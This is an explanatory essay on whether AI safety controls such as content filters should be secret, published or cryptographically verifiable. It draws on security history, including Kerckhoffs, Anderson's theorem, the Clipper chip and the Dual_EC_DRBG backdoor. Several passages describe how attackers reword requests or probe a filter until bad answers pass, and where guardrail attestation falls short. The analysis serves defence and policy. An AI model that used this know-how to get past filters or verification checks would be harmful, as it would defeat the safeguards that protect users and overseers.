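# Open, verifiable controls on AI systems compared with hidden or unverifiable ones

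## Hidden, published and verifiable controls

A control is a rule or mechanism that limits what an AI system, its users or its hardware can do. The company or state that runs a control is its operator. For example, a company that runs a chatbot may filter out dangerous requests, cap how much a customer can use, or add a statistical mark to the chatbot's text so that software can later recognise it as machine-made. A chip maker may build in a check on where its processors are running, and a laboratory may publish rules for its models to follow.

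Operators of AI systems keep some controls secret and publish others that the public must take on trust. A smaller number come with evidence that sceptical outsiders can test, sometimes using cryptography. Computer security specialists have long argued about whether secrecy protects a system or merely hides its faults, and a similar debate is now under way in AI policy. Much of it is about misuse. Someone may evade a control and use the AI system to do harm, or the operator, or anyone who captures the control, may use the control itself to do harm.

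### Four questions about a control

A company might put a filter in front of its chatbot to stop people from getting help with explosives. How open and verifiable that filter is depends on whether users know that it exists and what it blocks, whether the chatbot tells a user when the filter has acted, and whether anyone outside the company can check that the filter is in force.

Whether a control is published and whether it can be verified are separate questions, as a few versions of the same filter show.

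| What the company does | Users know it exists | Users know the rule | Users learn when it acts | Outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, and quietly gives worse answers to flagged requests | No | No | No | No |
| Mentions "safety filters" in its terms and shows a refusal message | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Publishes the full rule, but silently hands flagged requests to a weaker model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
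| Publishes the filter's code, shows a refusal message, and uses hardware that signs a statement about its software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps the rule secret and shows a refusal message, but proves that it applies the same rule to everybody | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A control is hidden if the operator conceals its existence, its rule or its activation from the people it affects. It is published if the rule is public, whether or not anyone can check that it is in force. It is verifiable if someone other than the operator can check that it is in force without relying on the operator's word. These labels can overlap. For example, a filter with a public rule and a silent fallback to a weaker model is both published and hidden. A filter can also be both hidden and verifiable if its rule is secret but a cryptographic proof shows that it is applied evenly.

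The computer scientist Ed Felten made much the same distinction in a post quoted in P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms*. He separated the public's knowing what the algorithm is from a sceptical member of the public's being able to verify, after the fact, that a particular run of it gave the correct output.

Anyone can type a dangerous request into the chatbot and see whether it refuses, but this is a weak check. Testers learn little about inputs they haven't tried, and the company can change the filter an hour later or treat accounts differently if they appear to belong to testers.

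### Who can exploit a control

The most obvious reason to hide a control is to make it harder for users to evade. Someone who wants a recipe for explosives can reword the request until the filter misses it, and the more they know about the rule, the fewer attempts they need. Tax offices keep their audit criteria secret for the same reason.

A company could abuse its explosives filter by stretching it to cover complaints about its own products, or by advertising the filter and leaving it switched off to save money. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the second risk. People who use someone else's AI agent, a program that plans and acts through a language model, often have only the developer's word that a safety filter is running.

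A third party can also take over the control. If staff can retune the filter remotely, so can a thief who has their passwords or a government that pressures the company. The danger is greatest with a backdoor, a concealed way to access or steer a system without its owner's knowledge, because the owner doesn't know to guard it.

Disclosure can also help competitors, who can copy a published filter or infer from it what the underlying model can do. This is not misuse, and the public may even benefit, but companies see it as a drawback. Jin and colleagues consider it unrealistic to make developers run their agents in the open, because the agents contain proprietary instructions.

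Publishing a rule exposes the operator to scrutiny, but it also gives information to people trying to evade it and to the operator's rivals. Keeping the rule secret slows both groups down, but leaves the operator free to do as it likes.

### Keys and designs

The classic account of what should stay secret is *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), in which Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". The opposite approach, which relies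 on attackers not knowing how a defence works, is called security through obscurity.

Kerckhoffs had practical reasons. A few people who exchange letters for a short while can get by on an ingenious trick. An army cannot, because its commanders have no chance to agree on a new system in mid-campaign, and every officer who carries the code book into an engagement may lose it there. Nobody has to be a traitor. Kerckhoffs also had a low opinion of the ciphers then in use. During the Russo-Turkish War an enciphered dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer had it translated within hours. (He was, luckily, the minister's son.)

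One advantage of a secret key over a secret design is that it is easier to replace. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, calls the key a "temporary variable". If someone steals it, the operator draws a new random number, distributes it and keeps all the machinery, whereas replacing a leaked design means inventing, testing and installing a new one. Kerckhoffs warned against relying too heavily on this. He thought the ability to change keys was essential but also a deceptive advantage, which an army could not count on through a long campaign, and until the key was changed the enemy could instantly read every message encrypted with the old one.

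The other reason is that the strength of a key can be measured. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. An attacker who tries them one by one needs about 2^127 attempts on average, which would take about five billion billion years at a trillion attempts a second. Each added bit doubles that time. No one can calculate such a figure for a secret design, because how long it stays secret depends on whether an employee talks or an engineer takes the product apart.

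However, that figure assumes that nobody knows a shortcut. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency urged those who run national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods built on different mathematics. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) read the advisory as implying that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for digital signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The estimated work needed to break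 a key had fallen, although the key was no shorter.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now depends more on agility, the ability to change algorithms, than on faith in any one of them. This extends to algorithms Kerckhoffs's advice that keys should be easy to change. Anthropic and OpenAI are meanwhile withholding their methods, which may allow more time for the move but cannot make the old algorithms secure again.

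It is less clear how far the principle applies to AI. Only the key of a cipher has to be secret, so its designer can publish the rest. A typical content filter is a trained classifier with no key. Someone with a copy can privately try millions of rewordings until one gets through, and the operator then has to retrain the filter because there is no key to change. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) think the AI community can learn a good deal from security researchers' disclosure norms, but they also point out ways AI systems differ from other security-critical systems. Anderson proved that opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally under idealised assumptions, so the effect of opening a real system depends largely on how it departs from those assumptions.

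### Tools for checking a promise

Suppose the company promises that every answer comes from model M and has passed filter F. It will not release M's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and would prefer not to release F. Several cryptographic methods can make this promise partly checkable. Most use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string.

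To make a **commitment**, the company combines the files of M and F with a random number, hashes them together and publishes the hash. The hash reveals nothing about the files, and the random number stops anyone from guessing at F and testing the guess. If the company later gives the files and the random number to a court or an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash and check whether these are the files the company committed to. The hashes won't match if the company hands over a laxer filter that it has since substituted for F. But a commitment is no evidence that the company ever ran the files. The company could also publish several commitments to different filters and later reveal whichever one suits it.

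A **digital signature** ties the promise to whoever made it. The company uses a private key to compute a signature over the exact text of the promise, and anybody can check that signature with the matching public key, which the company publishes. If one letter of the text changes, the check fails. Signatures are often combined with hashes. *KNOX* (2026), a design for a hardware-enforced sandbox for generative models, signs the hashes of a policy and of the inputs behind it so that nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy. A company can still sign a false promise, and anyone who steals the private key or breaks the mathematics behind it can sign in the company's name.

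The company might also sign one promise for the regulator and a different one for the public. A **transparency log**, which is a public, append-only list, makes that hard to hide. Each new state of the list comes with a hash that covers all the earlier entries, so an outsider who kept last month's hash can detect a deletion or a rewrite. If the company has to log every version of F, switching to a laxer one leaves a dated record. The entries don't have to be readable. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system for governments in which the records and the rules that govern them stay secret, but the public can still audit whether the records follow the rules, and nobody can back-date an entry. A log is of little use if nobody watches it, and it doesn't show software that the company runs without logging.

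**Attestation** uses special hardware to provide the missing connection between the promise and the machine that answers the user. Some processors can set aside an enclave, a region of memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. The platform hashes software as it loads into the enclave, producing a hash called a measurement. In the scheme of *Double Blind Evals* (2026), each layer measures the next before passing control to it, from the firmware up to the application. The platform then signs a report of the measurements with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The user supplies a fresh random number that the report must include, so that an old report cannot be replayed. The user then checks the signature and compares the measurements with those that M and F should produce.

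Jin and colleagues built a version of this for filters. A wrapper program containing a public filter ran the developer's private agent inside an enclave and attached a signed report to each response. The report covered the program and a hash of the question and answer. They tested the system with 210 attacks that altered a line of the filter's code, a byte of the report or the text of the response, and the check detected all of them. Running in the enclave increased response times by 34% on average, and the rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one.

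The mechanism works, but it covers less than a user might suppose. One of the filters in the trial, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material in the test data, so a user could receive a valid proof with an unsafe answer. Both the filter's model and the agent's model ran on outside servers that the enclave called over the network. The report covered only the code that made the calls, so the user still had to trust those servers to run the right models. A malicious developer can also practise against a public filter until the agent's bad answers get past it. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise the result as proof of safety.

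*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on services that relay requests to language models, warns that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". Users can't tell from a measurement what a program does until someone has audited the source code and shown that it compiles to exactly the program measured. Somebody also has to keep the list of approved measurements, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) identifies a conflict of interest if that is the organisation under scrutiny. Users also have to trust the maker of the hardware or the cloud company that runs it.

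A **zero-knowledge proof** does not need the special hardware. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, define it as a way for a prover to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green one that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks a friend whether he swapped them. A friend who was guessing would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting twenty answers right in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the man that the balls differ, but he still does not know which is red.

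In the company's case, the statement would be that this answer came from the M in the published commitment and passed the F in it. The user checks the proof against the commitment without learning anything about the weights. The proof doesn't show whether F is any good, and an answer without a proof could have come from anywhere. The main obstacle for now is cost, which *Beyond Training* (2026) puts at orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable for the largest models.

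## Whether publishing a defence helps attackers or defenders more

If a company publishes the code of its explosives filter, outside researchers can look for requests it fails to block and report them, but people who want explosives can look for the same requests without reporting them. Programmers have long argued about which group gains more from open software. In 2002 Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proved that under certain ideal conditions neither group gains more than the other.

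### Anderson's theorem

The theorem comes from the study of how software becomes more reliable as people test it. Testers find the obvious bugs first. Ten minutes of testing may turn up a bug that shows itself every ten minutes or so, and half an hour may turn up one that shows itself every 42 minutes, but a bug that shows itself once in ten years will probably survive. After a long period of testing and repair, the bugs that remain cause failures at a rate of roughly

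failure rate ≈ K / t

where t is the time spent testing and K depends on how good the code was to begin with. A large system that has to run for 100,000 hours between failures therefore needs at least that much testing. Security holes are one kind of bug, so the same formula gives the rate at which attackers find them.

Now suppose the vendor withholds the source code, and each bug takes λ times as long to find. This slows attackers down, which on its own would cut the failure rate to K/(λt). But it also slows down the testers. In t hours, they find only as many bugs as they would have found in t/λ hours with the code, so more bugs remain. The two effects cancel, and the failure rate is K/t again.

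For example, take K as 1, 10,000 hours of testing and a λ of 4. (Anderson cites an estimate of between 3 and 5 for mature systems.) An attacker would then need the following time, on average, to find a hole:

| | Attackers have the source code | Attackers do not |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had the source code | 10,000 hours | 40,000 hours |
| Testers did not | 2,500 hours | 10,000 hours |

A fully open system and a fully closed one are equally secure in Anderson's model. A vendor would prefer to show the code only to its own testers and get the 40,000 hours. Anderson replies that outsiders do most of the testing. A few dozen employees may work on a commercial product for months, but tens of thousands of volunteers then test it without the code, and their work soon contributes far more than the staff's, even if λ is 100. The worst case is a product that only outsiders have tested and whose code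 then leaks.

In-house testing may matter more now than it did then. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). An operator that tests its filter this thoroughly, with full access, has a better case for keeping it closed than Anderson's software vendors had.

The cancellation also depends on a particular mix of easy and difficult bugs. In Anderson's model of a well-tested program, the number of bugs with a failure rate near ε is proportional to 1/ε, or K/ε for some constant K. That means there are as many bugs that appear once in 100 to 1,000 hours as bugs that appear once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and the same holds for each rarer tenfold range, so testers who clear one range face just as many bugs in the next. A bug with rate ε survives t hours of testing with probability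 e^(−εt). Adding up ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) over all the rates gives K/t, the expected failure rate that remains after t hours.

Openness does matter with a different mix of bugs. If every bug takes an average of 1,000 hours to find with the source code, about one in 22,000 survives 10,000 hours of open testing. Closed testing is four times slower, so the same 10,000 hours are equivalent to only 2,500 hours of open testing, and one bug in 12 survives. Attackers on the closed system are slowed just as much, but they have so many more bugs to find that it fails about 450 times as often as the open one. After only 100 hours of testing, though, most bugs remain in both systems, and the open one fails 3.7 times as often. Anderson thinks real software is closer to his model. He cites a study of bug databases by Eric Rescorla, who found that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities shrinks very slowly,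 if at all.

The other assumptions are that bugs are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson gives many examples where these fail. For about 20 years, banks protected cash machine PINs with special processors whose design few people outside the payment industry had examined. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many similar ones soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. The bugs were related, so finding one helped people find the rest.

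Attackers also have an advantage because they need to find only one bug. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only one in a thousand.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson already doubted that vendors fix bugs promptly. IBM used to fix a fault in its mainframe operating systems only when customers reported it for the eighth time. Anderson also recalls giving one vendor nine months' warning before he published an attack, and the vendor spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame.

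AI has made the gap much easier to see. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of the flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity reviewed the ledger as it stood on 2 November. It listed 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 217 of these (about 4%) were marked as fixed, 4,866 more had been reported to the maintainers, and 193 had not yet been reported. In the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic's total count of findings, most of which are not in the ledger, grew by 11,813, and the number of fixes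 grew by 15.

The figure of 217 is too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they answered the report. That is 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported. Some of the rest don't need fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and decided that 19 of them did not describe vulnerabilities at all. (VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in an unflattering count.)

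Even if 12% of the flaws are fixed, that is far fewer than Anderson assumes. Testing only makes a system safer if somebody repairs what the testers find. If maintainers never fixed the other 88%, the failure rate would level off instead of falling as K/t, and further searching would mainly help attackers. There are too few people to check and repair the flaws. Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks each finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

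Few attackers seem to have used the published flaws so far. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of only two that had been used in attacks. How long this will last is unclear. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for the more serious flaws, starting in January 2027. Anderson thought that vendors often do little without a publication deadline. But if the deadline passes before the maintainers have a patch ready, attackers have time to use the flaw before it is fixed.

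The ledger doesn't show whether closed software has a better fix rate. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use Mythos on their own products, but they patch what they find without announcing it, so outsiders can't calculate their fix rate.

### How long a secret lasts

Cryptographers often say that there is no security through obscurity, but a famous Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships". Peter Swire, an American law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, proposed resolving this conflict by asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki summarises his approach in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

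| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

The route of a troopship is a military secret because the enemy could use it and the navy has nothing to gain from strangers' comments. Publishing the design of an encryption program used by millions of people is more likely to help defenders, because attackers can work out the design anyway and outside experts may find mistakes in it. The decision is harder when the same information would help both sides. For example, a bank that discovers a new kind of fraud wants to warn other banks without giving criminals the idea. Publishing a street map again changes very little because it is already public.

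Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why secrecy works so badly in computing. The pit may well stop a burglar the first time, but it won't stop him again, and it is useless once he has told his friends. The value of a secret therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they can share what they learn. An army risks lives each time it storms a fortified city, whereas a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times from home. In 2001 the US military was already reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers.

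Much like a firewall, a chatbot's filter can be tested repeatedly with little effort. Each refusal helps an attacker work out what the filter blocks, and one forum post can share that with everyone else. A secret rule is therefore unlikely to stay secret for long, although the operator can slow its discovery. Banning accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter makes further attempts take more effort. Retraining the filter often is similar to changing hidden defences between attacks, which Swire recommends because attackers then can't rely on what they learned earlier.

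The operator can also hide that the filter has acted. Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because a burglar who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing from it. Anthropic made a similar argument for hiding some of the limits on its Claude Fable 5 model, saying that attackers can probe safeguards they can see. Unlike a camera, though, a filter that quietly makes answers worse leaves evidence in those answers, and a patient attacker can compare them with another model's.

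The security writer Adam Shostack liked the model but raised a related objection in *Swire on Disclosure*. He thought defenders would struggle to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and would make bad decisions if they guessed too low. Swire replied that making this estimate was often difficult, and that surveillance was the one clear case.

Princeton CITP's blog post *Security by Obscurity* points out that the navy has to hide a troopship's route because a ship, unlike a message, can't be protected with an encryption key. AI filters have no key either, so their operators are in a similar position.

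Disclosure is also less useful for getting fixes installed when the product is a chatbot. When millions of people run a program on their own computers, the vendor has to tell all of them about a patch, and attackers will hear about it too. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can replace the filter without telling anyone, though it may still need outsiders to find the holes.

### Secrets kept from competitors

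Companies hide information from competitors as well as attackers. In a later article, Swire separated a "security motive" from a "competitive motive" and argued that the two are largely independent. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a firm may keep a trade secret because rivals would copy it, or publish a standard because other firms will then build products that work with it. Neither decision is much evidence of whether disclosure would make the product safer.

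The difficult case is a filter that would be safer if published but would also help a rival. The company would bear the whole commercial loss from publishing it, while much of the benefit would go to strangers the filter protects. The company is therefore likely to publish less than would be best for everyone, and will probably give security as the reason. Swire expected the strongest bias towards secrecy in monopolies and government agencies, which face little competition.

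Anderson found that security technology can serve commercial ends. Some mobile phones used cryptographic checks to recognise batteries from other manufacturers and refused to charge them. The PlayStation 2 did something similar with memory cartridges. These mechanisms protected the manufacturer's sales, but it is not obvious that they protected customers.

AI companies often argue that disclosure would weaken the incentive to innovate. Hall and colleagues note that software companies said the same for years, and that growing openness in security does not appear to have crippled the industry. The comparison is only suggestive, since a trained model may be easier to copy than a software business. However, a company worried only about competitors could show its filter to auditors who have agreed to keep it confidential.

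### Gaming a published rule

Publishing a scoring rule can make it less useful, because people change their behaviour to suit it. If a bank announces that it prefers applicants with three credit cards, some people will take out cards they don't need, and the bank will learn less from the number of cards an applicant has. Hall and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They know of no good parallel in security research, where publishing a system doesn't normally make it less useful. A good cipher, for example, works as well after publication as before. Hall and colleagues also warn that people who study an AI system without knowing what it optimises will understand it poorly and may miss its biases.

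Strategic classification is the mathematical study of this problem. The party that sets the rule knows that people will adapt to it, and each person adapts if they gain more than they lose by doing so. Suppose a lender wants to lend to everyone with a true credit score of at least 600, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 50 points. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 650, everyone with a true score of at least 600 can reach it and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes. But honest applicants with true scores between 600 and 650 have to make the effort to inflate them.

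If the lender's rule were perfectly secret, applicants wouldn't know what to inflate, and the lender could use a cutoff of 600. Problems start when the rule partly leaks and applicants guess at it by asking friends who got loans. A woman with a true score of 610 who thinks the cutoff is 630 will raise her score only to 630, so a lender with a cutoff of 650 will turn away a good customer. If the lender lowers the cutoff to 630 to accept her, it will also accept better-informed applicants with true scores of 580.

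In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) call the extra error from hiding the rule the "price of opacity". They give conditions under which this price is positive, so the lender would do better to publish the rule even if it cared only about its own accuracy. In experiments on a large set of loan requests, they found that the price can be quite large in practice. Secrecy most harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

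The lender can publish safely because it knows roughly how far people can inflate their scores, and can leave a margin. An explosives filter has no such margin, because an attacker can reword a request beyond recognition with almost no effort and still be asking for the same recipe. A filter strict enough to block every rewording would also block chemistry homework. Publishing a rule is therefore more attractive when gaming it is hard, as with credit scores, than when it is easy, although easy attempts also help attackers discover a secret rule.

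### Whether the lessons of software carry over to AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote plausible text, but held back the larger versions because it feared they would be used for fake news and fake reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on arguments from that field. Some said that security through obscurity doesn't work, and two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that researchers were borrowing these ideas without checking whether they fitted AI.

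Shevlane and Dafoe think that publishing a software flaw often works well because attackers would probably have found it anyway, engineers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in every building by hand.

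Many misuses of AI are closer to the locks. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects AI output may help defenders, but it can also help attackers. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that when they removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector can do the same, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as a reason not to make it freely available.

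Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. The most skilled attackers may not need it, and the least skilled can't follow it, although ready-made code lets more of them use the result. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of openness, such as making laboratories easier to hold to account. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies their conclusion to the release of whole models, and also calls it tentative.

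Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is weaker for controls than for models. Someone who downloads a powerful model gains an ability that nobody can take back, whereas someone who reads a filter's rules still has to get a request past the filter, which the operator can retrain. Their contrast between AI and software has also weakened since 2020. The Glasswing figures suggest that software patches no longer arrive as reliably as they assumed, at least in open-source projects.

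Hall and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from software security. They accept that hiding a design can slow attackers down, and object mainly to relying on it. They would like AI developers to adopt habits such as writing a threat model, a statement of which attacks a system is and isn't meant to withstand. The company with the explosives filter might say, for example, that it has tested the filter on English requests from ordinary accounts, but promises nothing about other languages. Users would then know what the filter covers, even if the company kept the code secret.

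They also recommend disclosure in stages, in which researchers report a flaw privately, give the developer time to fix it and then publish. AI companies often make this difficult. Many forbid the necessary testing in their terms of service, and some researchers have had to redact their findings. Hall and colleagues think that public demonstrations can convince organisations of a risk when warnings do not. Experts had doubted for years that removing names made a dataset anonymous, but organisations only took the risk seriously after researchers identified people in data that companies such as Netflix and AOL had already released and could no longer withdraw.

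It is less clear whom a researcher should tell about a flaw in an AI system than about one in ordinary software. Someone who finds a hole in a web browser can write to the company that makes it, but someone who finds that a chatbot recites private records from its training data could tell the developer, the owner of the records or the people they describe. These may want different things. For example, the developer may prefer to keep the matter quiet while it works on a fix, even though the people in the records would want to know at once.

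## Secret design choices in US encryption standards

Anderson and Swire mostly assume that whoever designs a defence wants it to work. People who rely on American encryption standards have not always been sure of that. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes the standards, but the NSA has designed parts of several. The NSA's job is to read foreign communications as well as to protect American ones. Between 1993 and 2006 it supplied a secret cipher, a set of unexplained numbers and a random number generator. The generator probably had a backdoor and the numbers almost certainly did not, but for years nobody outside the NSA could tell.

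### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen if they had a court order. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government would split into two parts. NIST would keep one part and the Treasury the other, so that neither could use the key alone. During a call the chip encrypted the conversation with a fresh key and sent a short extra field containing its serial number and a copy of the fresh key, encrypted with the permanent one. Police who recorded the call could read the serial number, collect the two parts of the permanent key and decrypt the conversation.

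The government published the escrow arrangement but classified the cipher, Skipjack. It invited five outside cryptographers to examine Skipjack, and in July 1993 they reported that they had found no significant weakness and that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping its design secret. The government kept the design secret because anyone who knew it could build a compatible telephone without the escrow. The secrecy therefore protected police access without benefiting callers, who had to trust the findings of five reviewers the government had chosen.

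The five seem to have been right about the cipher. After the NSA declassified it in 1998, academics soon broke slightly shortened versions but not the full one. The escrow, however, was flawed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a device and found, without needing the classified design, that a user could keep the encryption while sending an extra field that was useless to the police. Few people bought the telephones, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996. In 1997 eleven specialists, including Anderson, warned that any large store of other people's keys would be expensive to run and a tempting target for thieves. Nvidia now cites Clipper as a warning against putting kill switches in AI chips.

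### Dual_EC_DRBG

The public knew that the police could decrypt communications protected by Clipper. In 2006, however, NIST published a standard with four random number generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, may have let the NSA secretly read encrypted traffic. Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is.

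Dual_EC_DRBG uses points on an elliptic curve. Software can add two points to get a third, which means it can also multiply a point by a whole number (3Q is Q + Q + Q). Going backwards is much harder. Given Q and some enormous multiple of it, nobody knew a practical way to find the multiplier. The standard fixed two points, P and Q, and the software kept a secret number s, which changed at every step:

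output = sQ

next s = sP

Suppose whoever chose the points first picked a secret number d and set P equal to dQ. Anyone who knows d can multiply an output by it to get d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, which is the next value of s. They can then predict everything the generator will produce.

An example with ordinary numbers shows how this works. Suppose Q is 5, d is 3, P is 15 and s starts at 7. The generator outputs 35 (7 × 5) and changes s to 105 (7 × 15). An eavesdropper who sees 35 and knows d can multiply them to get 105, the new value of s, and so predict that the next output will be 525. With ordinary numbers anyone could find d by dividing 15 by 5, but on the curve only the person who chose d would know it.

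The real generator turns each point into a number by keeping one of its coordinates and drops 16 of the 256 bits before output. The eavesdropper therefore has to try up to 65,536 possible values for the missing bits and check them against the next output, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They did not say that anyone knew d. NIST responded to press coverage by saying there was no evidence that anyone did. This was true but not very reassuring, because points chosen with a secret d look exactly like points chosen without one. The standard included an optional method for users to generate their own points, but products that needed government certification had to use the ones supplied.

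The generator also had bugs so obvious that they puzzled cryptographers, and NIST and the NSA released it with very little explanation, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's post *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). *Dual_EC_DRBG*, an encyclopedia article, notes that critics had published some of its weaknesses before it became a formal standard. Companies used it anyway. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used software library. RSA denied that it had knowingly put a backdoor in its products.

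The NSA developed the generator, and whoever chose the points could have kept d. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 describe an NSA programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and influence its standards. The *New York Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered this weakness. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. Michael Wertheimer, who ran the NSA's research, wrote in 2015 that it was regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after 2007, but he did not admit to a backdoor.

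The claim that the NSA kept d and used it to read anyone's traffic is an inference, because nobody has published d or a message decrypted with it. The inference is strong, since an agency with no use for d could easily have derived Q by a method that left nobody knowing d. Green discusses the difficulty of proving a backdoor in *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, which is about a proposed addition to web encryption, co-written by an NSA official, that would have exposed more of the generator's output to eavesdroppers. He writes that "you never really get absolute proof" of backdoors, because an innocent explanation can always be made to fit, so he looks for patterns of unlikely coincidences instead.

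### A changed constant in Juniper's firewalls

The American company Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in its NetScreen firewalls, which many organisations relied on to encrypt connections between their offices. Juniper knew about the possible backdoor, but said in 2013 that it had generated its own Q and that a second generator scrambled the output so that nobody outside would see the raw numbers.

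In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' software, and that an attacker could use it to decrypt private connections. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Stephen Checkoway and colleagues (2016) took apart successive versions of the software and found that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q with another one in 2012 and left the rest of the generator unchanged.

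Checkoway and colleagues found that Juniper's second generator, which should have made the new Q useless, never ran. The two generators shared a counter, and by the time the first had finished, the counter had already reached the value at which the second stops. The firewall therefore used the first generator's raw output. They also found that the 2008 release that introduced Dual_EC_DRBG had lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, a random value that each firewall sends unencrypted at the start of a connection. The longer value was enough for someone with the right secret to recover s and then the keys. To test this, they installed their own Q on a real firewall and decrypted a connection just by listening to it.

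Nobody has proved who changed the constant. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators suspected hackers linked to the Chinese government, but the evidence is not public. It is also unclear whether the 2008 errors were deliberate. Juniper never showed how it generated its original Q, so somebody may have held the secret to that one too, and would have lost access when Q was changed in 2012.

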